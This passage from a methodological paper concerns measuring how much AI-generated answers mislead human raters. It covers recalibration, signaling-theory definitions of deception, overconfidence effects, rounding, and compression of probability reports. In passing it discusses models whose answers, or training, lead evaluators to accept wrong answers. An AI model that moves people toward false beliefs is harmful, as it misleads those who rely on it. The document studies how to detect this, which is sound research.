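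Raters' decisions about whether to check an answer are also evidence of their credences. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad for a rater as having to check it, then by the formula in the section on verdicts, checking is worthwhile at any credence below 0.8. A rater whose credence is really 0.9 would skip the check, and one whose credence is 0.6 would make it. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, studied a similar choice. Their participants used five cues to judge whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide, and could consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. Sieck and Arkes hypothesized that people neglect such aids partly because they are overconfident in their own judgment. This could be true only if the overconfidence is in their beliefs, since merely reporting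 too high a number would give them no reason to refuse help.

People also skip checks out of boredom and make unnecessary ones out of curiosity. To allow for this, the researcher can offer raters the same check on draws from an urn with known probabilities. If raters check answers they called 90% likely to be correct about as often as they check draws with a 60% probability, they probably don't believe their own reports.

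### Whose probabilities the signaling game uses

Some readers of signaling theory might defend recalibration even if raters sincerely believe what they report. The probabilities in Skyrms's definition need not be anyone's credences, since the theory also covers bacteria. Fallis and Lewis follow Skyrms, but add in a footnote that although the probabilities may not be the receiver's credences, they are probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. They point out that from an objective standpoint, each state has a probability of 0 or 1.

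The receiver's standpoint could mean either what the receiver believes after getting the signal or how often each state holds when the sender sends that signal. Fallis and Lewis calculate the second in their examples. In one, the two states are equally common, and the sender uses a certain signal three quarters of the time in state 1 and three eighths of the time in state 2. State 1 therefore holds in 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.375), or two thirds, of the cases with that signal, and they assign the receiver that probability.

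This does no harm in Fallis and Lewis's examples because they assume that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's strategy, as if they knew it. Belief and frequency then agree. Evolution or long experience could bring this about. Fallis and Lewis say that the theory doesn't require this assumption. They adopt it so that their cases of deception don't depend on the receiver being ill-informed or irrational. But people who read AI answers may well be ill-informed about how often the model is right, and then the two readings give different results.

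On the frequency reading, the probability after the signal is the share of such answers that are right, which is 0.6 in the example. Recalibration is the correct procedure on this reading because it estimates that share. On the credence reading, the probability is 0.9 if that is what the rater believes, and recalibration replaces the credence of interest with a frequency.

The credence reading makes much more sense for people. Fallis and Lewis themselves write that someone can be misled if "her credences end up further from the truth". The frequency reading has an odd consequence for liars. Suppose half of all claims of some kind are true, but only 10% of the ones a swindler makes. When the swindler makes a false claim, its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 on the frequency reading. That is closer to the truth, so the claim counts as misleading nobody, even if every customer believes it.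 The researcher also wouldn't need to ask raters what they believe on this reading, since she could calculate the frequencies from the model's answers and an answer key.

Frequencies also depend on which answers the researcher counts. Fallis and Lewis discuss the philosopher Gregory McWhirter's definition of deception, which involves receivers who know only how senders behave on average. A sender can deceive them by using a signal differently from the rest of the population. Fallis and Lewis reject this definition, partly because deception is possible even when all senders behave alike, but chatbot users are often in the position it describes. Suppose confidently written answers are right 80% of the time across all chatbots and 60% of the time for one particular model. A reader who gives that model's confident answers a credence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated for chatbots in general and overconfident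 by 20 percentage points for this one. Recalibration could leave the report at 0.8 or lower it to 0.6, depending on whether the researcher counts answers from all chatbots or only from this model.

A theory of communication can include both what receivers believe and what is true. *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, a working paper in economics, models receivers who interpret signals using inaccurate beliefs about their environment. For an experiment on AI answers, this means recording separately what raters believe and how often the answers are right.

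### Wrong answers also mislead calibrated raters

Raters can move toward false answers without being miscalibrated. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a rater whose credence in each answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after reading it is perfectly calibrated. But their credence in the wrong answers also rises by 20 points, so a researcher who looks only at those answers will find that the model misleads people every time.

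The rater still gains from reading the answers. When an answer is right, their credence in the true state rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a gain of log₂(0.7 ÷ 0.5), or 0.49 bits. When it is wrong, their credence in the true state falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a loss of 0.74 bits. The average change is

0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.12 bits.

If only 50% of the answers were right, the same shifts would lose the rater 0.13 bits on average. The rater breaks even when about 60% are right. The table adds two cases in which raters move to 0.9:

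| Share of answers that are right | Credence in the answer after reading | Shift toward the false state on wrong answers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 | 20 points | +0.12 bits |
| 50% | 0.7 | 20 points | −0.13 bits |
| 90% | 0.9 | 40 points | +0.53 bits |
| 60% | 0.9 | 40 points | −0.42 bits |

We can't use the shifts on wrong answers to tell the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. These shifts can also make an improvement look like a decline. If a model's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% and its readers stay calibrated, each wrong answer moves them twice as far as before. But wrong answers are a third as common, and readers learn more than four times as much on average.

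The last row shows raters who report 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time. If they believe what they report, they lose an average of 0.42 bits by reading the answers. If their credence is really 0.6, they gain 0.03 bits. So whether the model informs people or harms them can depend on whether the mistake is in their beliefs or their reports.

The calibrated rater has in a sense allowed for the model's errors in advance. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post about the predatory fireflies from the first section, asks whether a signal still deceives once receivers have "priced in" the deception. For two-option questions, allowing for errors makes the shift in credence smaller but removes it only when the answers carry no information. A rater who allows for a 30% error rate moves to 0.7 instead of 1, and one who allows for a 50% error rate doesn't move. *Animal deception and the content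 of signals*, a later paper by Fallis and Lewis, gives a new account of what signals mean, on which the fireflies' mimicry does mislead its victims. That account depends on the content of the signal, so shifts in credence alone couldn't test it.

Any informative but imperfect source sometimes moves people toward something false. A weather forecaster who is right 70% of the time does so on three days in ten. The wrong forecasts are misleading by the definitions in the first section, but they are not deceptive unless the forecaster benefits from them in a way that explains why they continue. A researcher who reports how raters' credences shift on wrong answers should therefore also report the shifts on right answers and the share of answers that are right.

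Wen and colleagues' comparison of false positive rates is fairly safe from this problem because training hardly changed the models' accuracy, so evaluators had no good reason to trust the trained models more.

Selecting errors can also distort what researchers count as misplaced trust. *Critical or Compliant?* calls people miscalibrated if they miss a flaw in a model's reasoning and still report high trust in the model or high agreement with its verdict. When the flaw was an omitted step, this happened in 35% of cases with an incorrect verdict and 42% with a correct one. But when someone misses an omitted step and agrees with a correct verdict, the answer has not moved their credence toward a false conclusion, though they may think too highly of the reasoning.

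### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On two-option questions, the switch from one to the other typically happens where people get about 75% right. *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008) describes a similar pattern in people's estimates of their own performance, which are too high on difficult tasks and too low on easy ones.

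This hard-easy effect is poor evidence of a flaw in people's thinking. A rater might have a credence of 0.7 on every question and be right 70% of the time in the long run. If by luck they get 5 out of 10 right on one test and 9 out of 10 on another, they will look overconfident by 20 points on the first, which seems hard, and underconfident by 20 on the second, which seems easy. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, proves that the effect appears whenever average confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. This is true of perfectly calibrated people and of people who click through the experiment without reading the questions. Merkle also finds that, in a model of confidence with random error, the effect would disappear only if the error were many times larger than researchers have estimated.

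The choice of questions matters too. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed experiments with two-option general-knowledge questions. In some, the researchers sampled the questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries. In the rest, they chose the questions another way or did not explain how they chose them.

| | Other questions (95 samples of participants) | Randomly sampled questions (35 samples) |
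|---|---|---|
| Mean reported probability | 73% | 73% |
| Share of answers that were right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |

People were equally confident whether researchers picked the questions or sampled them at random, but they did worse on the picked ones. Juslin and colleagues suggest that researchers tend to pick trick questions, on which a generally sound rule of thumb gives the wrong answer. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for the picked questions and 5 for the random ones. So difficulty doesn't account for the whole difference, though some overconfidence remained on hard questions even with random sampling. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, defend the view that overconfidence is real against such criticisms. Juslin and colleagues reply that the studies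 supporting this view used difficult questions, on which even unbiased people would look overconfident.

A set of wrong AI answers is far from a random sample. "A detailed, confident answer is usually right" may be a sound rule for a good model, but the researcher has kept only the cases where it fails. Wen and colleagues' questions, with their tempting wrong options, raise a similar problem. High confidence on such questions shows that people believed false answers, but it doesn't show that they are generally too trusting.

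The effect also complicates comparisons between models, because a weaker model's answers give raters a harder test. If raters report 0.75 for every answer, they are 15 points overconfident about a model that is right 60% of the time and 10 points underconfident about one that is right 85% of the time. This difference can arise even if the two models' arguments are equally persuasive. A comparison group that sees only the answers, without the arguments, would show whether the weaker model's arguments are more persuasive.

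### How random error creates both overconfidence and underconfidence

Reports also vary at random, so a person whose belief hasn't changed may mark 80 today and 65 tomorrow. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used this to resolve a contradiction between two lines of research. Researchers who study how people revise their opinions average the reports at each objective probability and usually find underconfidence. Calibration researchers usually find overconfidence, but they group judgments by the report and calculate the share that were right. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and found both results in the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people report a true judgment with random error.

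For example, a rater reads 200 AI answers and has a credence of 0.9 in 100 of them and 0.5 in the other 100. These credences are perfectly calibrated, so 90 answers in the first group and 50 in the second are right. In each group, the rater accidentally reports the other group's credence 20% of the time.

Of the 100 answers the rater reports at 0.9, 80 have a 90% chance of being right and 20 have a 50% chance, so 72 + 10 = 82 are right. The rater looks overconfident by 8 points. But the rater's average report for the 100 answers with a 90% chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so the rater also looks underconfident by 8 points. Neither result reflects the rater's beliefs, which are accurate.

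This seems to be an ideal case for recalibration, since the beliefs are right and only the reports are wrong. The researcher would change each 0.9 to 0.82 and each 0.5 to 0.58, because 58% of the answers reported at 0.5 are right. That gives the correct average over all 200 answers, but not over the 60 wrong ones:

| | All 200 answers | The 60 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean credence | 0.70 | 0.57 |
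| Mean report | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mean recalibrated report | 0.70 | 0.65 |

If the rater started at 0.5, the true shift on wrong answers is about 7 points. The raw reports give 12, and recalibration increases the error by giving 15. This happens because the rater had a credence of only 0.5 in 50 of the 60 wrong answers. The mean credence in wrong answers reported at 0.9 is about 0.68, but recalibration assigns them 0.82 because it uses the mix of credences among all answers reported at 0.9. The third premise of the argument for recalibration fails here, but averaging over all answers hides this.

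### Choosing a correction

The best correction depends on where the error comes from. Random errors make a mean shift less precise but do not bias it, provided they are as likely to be too high as too low at every level of credence, for right and wrong answers alike. Juslin and colleagues estimate a random error variance of about 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 14 points for a single report. This error contributes only 1.4 points to the standard deviation of an average over 100 independent reports. For errors of this kind, the researcher needs more raters rather than a correction.

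To study the hard-easy effect, Juslin and colleagues borrow a method from earlier research and split each set of questions in two. They measure accuracy on one half and overconfidence on the other, so that a lucky run of right answers can't affect both figures. Before any correction, overconfidence in 17 of their own data sets rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Splitting the questions reduced this to 4.2 points. Correcting instead for random error near the ends of the scale reduced it to 4.1, and the two corrections together left 2.0, which was not statistically significant. They warn that each correction adds assumptions and that mistakes can accumulate when researchers combine corrections.

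The split-half method assumes little and is useful for comparing raters' overconfidence about different AI models. The correction for random error is riskier in a study of deception. The statistical model behind it, which Merkle also uses, assumes that people's underlying credences are perfectly calibrated and attributes the remaining discrepancies to error in the reports. Because it assumes calibration, it can show that the data are compatible with calibrated beliefs, but not that the raters' beliefs are calibrated.

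Systematic misreporting, such as the pull of reports toward 50%, needs a correction that doesn't use the accuracy of the AI answers. The researcher can use raters' errors on known probabilities, as in the section on bets, or follow some of the reports with choices between bets and lotteries. The researcher can then divide the reported shift into three parts:

reported shift = (report − credence) + (credence − share right) + (share right − starting credence).

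Suppose the choices suggest that raters who report 0.9 have a mean credence of 0.78, and that 60% of the answers they give 0.9 are right. Of the 40-point reported shift from 0.5 to 0.9, 12 points are misreporting, 18 are mistaken belief, and 10 are justified by the answers' accuracy. Recalibration would remove both the misreporting and the mistaken belief, but a study of misleading answers should remove only the misreporting.

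## How people use a probability scale, and what that does to measured shifts

Raters who know what they believe still have to express it as a number. Most people round, some write 50 to mean that they have no idea, and reported probabilities are generally closer to the middle of the scale than they should be. These habits distort measured shifts in different ways, and some are much easier to correct for than others.

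### Rounding

*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analyzes a long-running survey that asks older Americans every two years for the percent chance of events such as living to 75 or losing their job. The answers cluster at multiples of 5 and 10, and individuals mostly keep the same rounding habits from one wave to the next. About half the respondents answered more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. Someone in the first group might distinguish 2% from 4% but never give an answer between 50% and 60%.

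This unevenness matters because raters who start undecided make small shifts in the middle of the scale. In the running example, Model 1 raises raters' credence in the false option from 0.50 to 0.55. A rater who rounds to tens in the middle of the scale then reports 50 or 60, so a true 5-point shift is measured as 0 or 10. The same rater might report a shift from 0.90 to 0.95 exactly.

Giustinelli and colleagues propose treating each report as an interval whose width depends on how coarsely the person rounds. They infer the rounding from that person's other answers, separately for the center (25 to 75) and the tails. If all of a rater's central answers are multiples of ten, a report of 60 could mean anything from 55 to 65, and a move from 50 to 60 could reflect a shift of anywhere from 0 to 20 points. This range accounts for the uncertainty from rounding, but it is too wide to be much use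 for one rater, and inferring how someone rounds requires many answers from them.

People often give round numbers for reasons other than uncertainty. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, examined how German households divided 100% among ranges of future inflation. Of 2,972 households, 92% used only multiples of five and 71% only multiples of ten. When asked why they had rounded, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify, and 14% said they were uncertain. Judging by how widely they spread their probabilities, the 14% were no more uncertain than the others.

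### Fifty-fifty and the ends of the scale

The number 50 is a special case because people also say "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know. Enke and Graeber give an example in *Cognitive uncertainty*, a column about their research. In 2011, intelligence officers told Barack Obama there was a 30% to 95% chance that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound, and Obama replied, "This is 50:50."

Surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, often show a spike of answers at 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) found that the spike vanished when people chose from a scale with explicit response options instead of supplying a number. In *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012), 1,020 people estimated their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know. They were more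 likely to say they didn't know when they had answered 50% than when they had given another number. The "don't know" answers were also less closely related to people's age and illnesses.

Writing 50 to mean "no idea" may do little harm on a two-option question, since 0.5 is a reasonable credence for someone with no idea. With four options, it can reverse the sign of the measured shift. Suppose a rater with no idea has a credence of 0.25 in option B but writes 50. The model's answer raises the credence to 0.45, and the rater, who now has an opinion, writes 45. The true shift is 20 points toward B, but the measured shift is 5 points away from it.

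Some people also favor the ends of the scale. Giustinelli and colleagues mention a conjecture that some respondents choose whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the probability they find most plausible. In the running example, this habit would produce the same reports as the five-point scale in the section on confidence ratings, so it would hide Model 1's effect.

A visual scale helps reduce the overuse of 0%, 50% and 100%. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned Dutch adults to type a number or click on a line from 0% to 100%. People who clicked gave fewer of these three answers, especially if they were less comfortable with numbers. For data already collected, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, offer two procedures that estimate how many 50s a numerical scale would have produced and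 redistribute the excess. These procedures can correct an average, but they can't identify which raters meant "no idea", so they don't help count how many people an answer misled.

### Compression and cognitive uncertainty

Compression is the pull of reports toward a default value, such as 50%. Danz and colleagues found one form of it, a center bias, when people were shown the odds of winning a prize. But reports are compressed even when the odds aren't shown, and one likely cause is that people find the judgment difficult.

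Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, gave 500 people problems about two bags of colored balls. A computer chose one of the bags, and participants knew what each bag contained and how likely it was to be chosen. After seeing one or more balls from the chosen bag, they stated the probability that it was bag A. They then reported how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of their own. Enke and Graeber call the remaining doubt cognitive uncertainty. It is doubt about one's own reasoning, not about which bag was chosen, so a person can be certain that 50% is the best answer.

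People who reported more cognitive uncertainty gave more compressed answers. When they reported none, their answers rose by 0.71 points for each one-point rise in the correct probability. At 50% uncertainty, answers rose by about 0.50 points. Writing the problems' numbers as algebraic expressions increased both uncertainty and compression. Reported uncertainty was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 between people's reports when they met the same problem twice.

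Enke and Graeber explain this with a model in which people combine a noisy impression of the right answer with a default, and rely more on the default when the impression is noisier. They point out that people who sometimes answer at random would produce the same averages. But the two explanations imply different numbers of raters on each side of 50%. If all ten of Model 1's raters compress their reports, all ten still report more than 50%, but if some answer at random, a few will seem to have moved toward the truth.

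These experiments compare the probabilities people report with the correct ones, so they don't show whether people's beliefs are compressed or only their reports. Separating the two requires changing the default without changing the belief.

### Zihlmann's experiments

Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, attempts this by changing the number of categories in the question. The model is

report = (1 − a) × belief + a × default.

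The weight a is 0 for a person who reports their belief exactly and 1 for a person who reports only the default. Zihlmann assumes the default gives each category on the screen an equal share.

In the clearest of the four studies, 101 people in a laboratory estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. Some participants divided 100% between ranking first and not ranking first, which makes the default 50%. The others divided it among first, second, third and fourth, which makes the default 25%. In both cases, only the estimate for ranking first affected participants' pay.

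People's average reported chance of coming first in a group of four was 37.7% with two categories and 21.6% with four. The correct average is 25%, because one person in each group comes first. A researcher who used two categories would therefore conclude that people were overconfident, while one who used four would not.

Zihlmann uses the gap to estimate a. Since chance decided who saw which question, the average belief should be the same in both groups. Subtracting one average report from the other removes it:

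0.377 − 0.216 = a × (0.50 − 0.25), so a = 0.64.

Turning the model around then gives the belief:

belief = (report − a × default) ÷ (1 − a).

With a at 0.644 before rounding, this is (0.377 − 0.322) ÷ 0.356, or about 15.5%. On this estimate, people were underconfident.

The other studies applied the same method to different events. In the first, participants judged which urn a colored ball had come from, and Zihlmann changed the default by splitting one of two urns into two identical ones. In the third, 415 people in a World Cup betting pool gave either one probability for a combined result, such as "France wins or draw", or separate probabilities for the win and the draw. The fourth used a German central bank survey of 2,477 people that divided possible inflation rates into 10 or 14 ranges. The inferred averages in the first, third and fourth rows follow from the formula above.

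| Event | Defaults | Mean reports | a | Mean inferred belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball came from urn A | 33% and 50% | 45.6% and 50.0% | 0.26 | 50% |
| Ranking first of four | 25% and 50% | 21.6% and 37.7% | 0.64 | 15.5% |
| Football results | 50% and 67% | 54.1% and 61.6% | 0.45 | 57% |
| Inflation between −2% and 2% | 20% and 43% | 5.7% and 8.7% | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The average report moved with the default every time. In the three paid studies, participants learned that accuracy would pay best but did not see the odds, so the center bias that Danz and colleagues found is an unlikely explanation. Compression was only an average tendency. Among urn reports that missed the correct probability, 61% to 72% fell between it and the default, while 17% to 25% erred toward the nearer end of the scale.

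The evidence that inferred beliefs are closer to real ones is weaker. Zihlmann reports that inferred beliefs did not depend on the number of categories. But with two groups, the formula makes their average inferred beliefs equal whatever people believe. A third group with a different default would provide a real test, because its average inferred belief could differ from that of the other two.

Comparisons with outside facts gave mixed results. For the urns, where the correct probability is known, the inferred belief was at least as close to it as the report in about 80% of cases, but the average error was not significantly smaller until Zihlmann excluded answers that looked like slips. For the football matches, the inferred beliefs predicted the results with a smaller average absolute error than the reports did. However, stretching reports away from the middle will often reduce absolute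 error, which rewards exaggeration like the linear scoring rule in the section on bets. The squared error, which doesn't reward exaggeration, was no better. The inferred beliefs did predict the bettors' own choices in the main pool better than the reports did on both measures.

In the ranking study, 15.8% of participants picked first place as their most likely rank, which is close to the inferred 15.5%. These are different quantities, though. If everyone gave themselves a 20% chance of coming first and a higher chance of some other rank, nobody would pick first place as their most likely rank.

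### What the correction assumes

Zihlmann's result depends on the assumption that people's default for ranking first of four is 25%. Enke and Graeber offer no theory of where defaults come from and suggest that they may depend partly on which answers make sense in the context. If the default were 20%, a would be 0.54 and the average inferred belief 23.5%, and the underconfidence would almost disappear. Sampling error is also large. The size of the reported effect implies a standard error of about 0.18 for a in this study, so the data are compatible with any value from 0.3 to nearly 1.

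The correction also assumes that the weight a does not depend on the number of categories or on the belief itself. Zihlmann found no sign that it depends on the number of categories. Dependence on the belief is more worrying, because Enke and Graeber found less cognitive uncertainty when the correct probability was near 0 or 1. Suppose a is 0.3 on average but only 0.1 for the six raters whom Model 2 left with a credence of 0.95. Those raters report 0.905. Correcting this with the average a gives (0.905 − 0.15) ÷ 0.7, or 1.08, which is too high to be a probability. Zihlmann acknowledges that the method may fail near the extremes and that it corrects averages better than individual reports.

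For a test of deception, the most important assumption is that changing the categories changes only what people report, not what they believe. Seeing "second", "third" and "fourth" written out might lower people's belief that they came first by reminding them of the other places they could have finished. Zihlmann leaves open whether people's decisions also depend on the default. If a rater would bet, or decide whether to check an answer, as though their credence were 0.7, that is arguably the credence that matters. Adjusting it to 0.8 would make the model look more misleading than it was.

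### What compression does to a shift

If Zihlmann's model is right, and a rater has the same a and the same default before and after reading an answer, the default cancels out:

reported shift = (1 − a) × true shift.

With a at 0.3, reported shifts in percentage points are 70% of the true ones, wherever the rater started. Model 2's shift falls from 25 points to 17.5. The direction of every shift survives, as does the ratio between the models. The other units from the first section are less fortunate. In the running example, raters with credences of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.95 report 0.465, 0.535 and 0.815, which gives these averages:

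| Mean shift toward B | Model 1, true | Model 1, reported | Model 2, true | Model 2, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 5 | 3.5 | 25 | 17.5 |
| Bits | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Doublings of the odds | 0.29 | 0.20 | 2.43 | 1.20 |

In doublings of the odds, compressed reports show 70% of Model 1's effect and only 49% of Model 2's. Compression shrinks large shifts most in this unit because it keeps reports away from the ends of the scale, where log-odds grow fastest. Even a rater who is certain of B reports only 0.85, which is 2.5 doublings from even odds.

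The size of a shift in bits also depends on the starting point. A move from 0.2 to 0.4 is one bit, but the rater reports a move from 0.29 to 0.43, which is 0.57 bits. This is another reason to prefer percentage points when raters may be compressing their reports.

Changing the question between the two reports creates a shift out of nothing. Suppose a researcher first asks for a probability for each of four options and, after raters read the model's answer, asks whether that answer is correct or not. The default rises from 0.25 to 0.50. A rater whose credence in B stays at 0.25 reports 0.25 the first time. The second time, with a at 0.3, they report

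0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.325.

The answer appears to have moved them 7.5 points toward B, more than Model 1's entire true effect. The error equals *a* times the change in the default, so it is the same for every credence. It cancels when the researcher compares two models using the same pair of questions, but it will make both models look more misleading than they are. Using the same categories both times avoids the error.

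### When compression puts two models in the wrong order

If raters compress their reports toward 0.5 by the same fraction a for both models, the order of the models doesn't change. It can change if one model's answers make raters compress less. Suppose a is 0.4 after a clumsy answer and 0.2 after a fluent, well-organized one. Raters with a credence of 0.8 in B then report 0.68 after the clumsy answer and 0.74 after the fluent one, although they believe B equally in both cases.

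If the fluent answer is slightly less persuasive and leaves raters at 0.75, they report 0.70, which is still higher than the 0.68 they report after the clumsy one. If they started at 0.5, the researcher measures a shift of 20 points for the fluent answer and 18 for the clumsy one, when the true shifts are 25 and 30. With these values of a, the measured order is wrong whenever the clumsy answer's true shift is larger than the fluent answer's by less than a third (0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33). In the running example, Model 2's shift is five times Model 1's. Even if raters didn't compress at all after Model 1's answer, a would have to be more than 0.8 after Model 2's for the measured order to be wrong.

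It is unknown whether fluent answers lower a, the degree of compression toward the default. They may, because Enke and Graeber found that harder problems increase compression, and a clear explanation can make a judgment feel easier. Persuasion toward B raises reports everywhere on the scale, while a lower a raises reports above the default and lowers those below it. If a fluent answer also makes people who doubt B report lower numbers, weaker compression is probably part of the explanation.

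Differences between raters can reverse the order too. Suppose half the raters report their credences exactly and the other half compress theirs with an a of 0.5. One model moves only the first half, by 20 points, and another moves only the second half, by 30 points. The true average shifts are 10 and 15, but the reported ones are 10 and 7.5, because the second model persuaded only the raters who use less of the scale.

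### Raters' own scales

Survey researchers have a similar problem with happiness ratings, where one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, addressed it with calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. In one, respondents rated how dark a circle was on a slider from 0 to 100. About 3,350 online workers answered 18 such questions, some visual and some about the well-being of imaginary people.

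Apart from random error, each person's answers were close to a straight-line function of everyone else's, so two numbers describe how a person uses the scale. The shifter moves all of their answers up or down, and the stretcher spreads them out or squeezes them together. Compression is one case, with a stretcher of 1 − a and a shifter of a × default.

Comparing each rater's reports before and after removes any constant amount the rater adds to both. If someone adds 10 points to every report, the 10 points cancel when one report is subtracted from the other. The comparison doesn't correct for how much of the scale a rater uses, so someone who uses half the scale still reports half the shift. Benjamin and colleagues criticize the usual statistical method for repeated surveys, which subtracts each person's average, for the same reason.

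Dividing each rater's reported shift by an estimate of their stretcher gives a noisy and biased result when there are few calibration questions. Suppose a rater's true stretcher is 0.7 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A reported shift of 17.5 points becomes 35 or 19.4, for an average of 27.2 instead of 25. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for the whole group. A statistical model with a separate stretcher for each rater can also reduce the noise by pulling poorly measured stretchers toward the group's average.

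A correction like this depends on people's habits of scale use persisting, and they seem to. Over a median of seven weeks, about half of the variation between people in the shifter was stable, as was nearly 90% of the variation in the stretcher. But only about three fifths of the differences in scale use were common to different kinds of question. The rest were specific to a subject, so calibration questions about circles would miss them. People's scale use also differed more at some points on the scale than at others, so calibration questions should cover the range of credences the researcher expects.

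### Known probabilities and randomized formats

The events with known probabilities from the section on bets are the natural calibration questions for credences, and raters can answer them as a warm-up. If a rater reports 29% for drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls in 100 and 71% for one with 80, the slope is (71 − 29) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.7, so a is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These questions take little time and will also show whether a rater misunderstands the scale or never goes above 90%.

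Warm-up urn problems probably underestimate compression in judgments of AI answers, because reading a percentage off an urn is easier than judging an argument. In Zihlmann's ranking study, which the same participants did right after the urn problems, compression (a) was 0.64, compared with 0.26 for the urns. The sampling error is large, but a correction based on the urns might have removed less than half of the compression in the ranks. Harder warm-up items would be more realistic, but people make real mistakes on those, so the researcher would again have to separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken reports.

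Researchers can measure compression on the answers themselves by randomizing the response format, as Zihlmann did. On a four-option question, half the raters would give a probability for every option, and the other half would say only how likely option B is to be correct. Measuring compression separately for each model would also show whether a fluent model's answers lower the value of a.

This method needs a much larger sample. If reports have a standard deviation of 25 points and each rater gives one, the standard error of a is √(2 ÷ n), where n is the number of raters per format. With 50 raters per format it is 0.2, which is too large to be of much use. Estimating the difference in a between two models with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 raters per format for each model, or 1,600 in all. The method also doesn't work on ordinary two-option questions, where the default is 50% in either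 format.

A researcher who can't do this can still show how much the conclusion depends on a. A reported shift of 17.5 points from 50% corresponds to a true shift of 20 points if a is 0.13, the lowest value in Zihlmann's studies, and to almost 49 points if a is 0.64, the highest.
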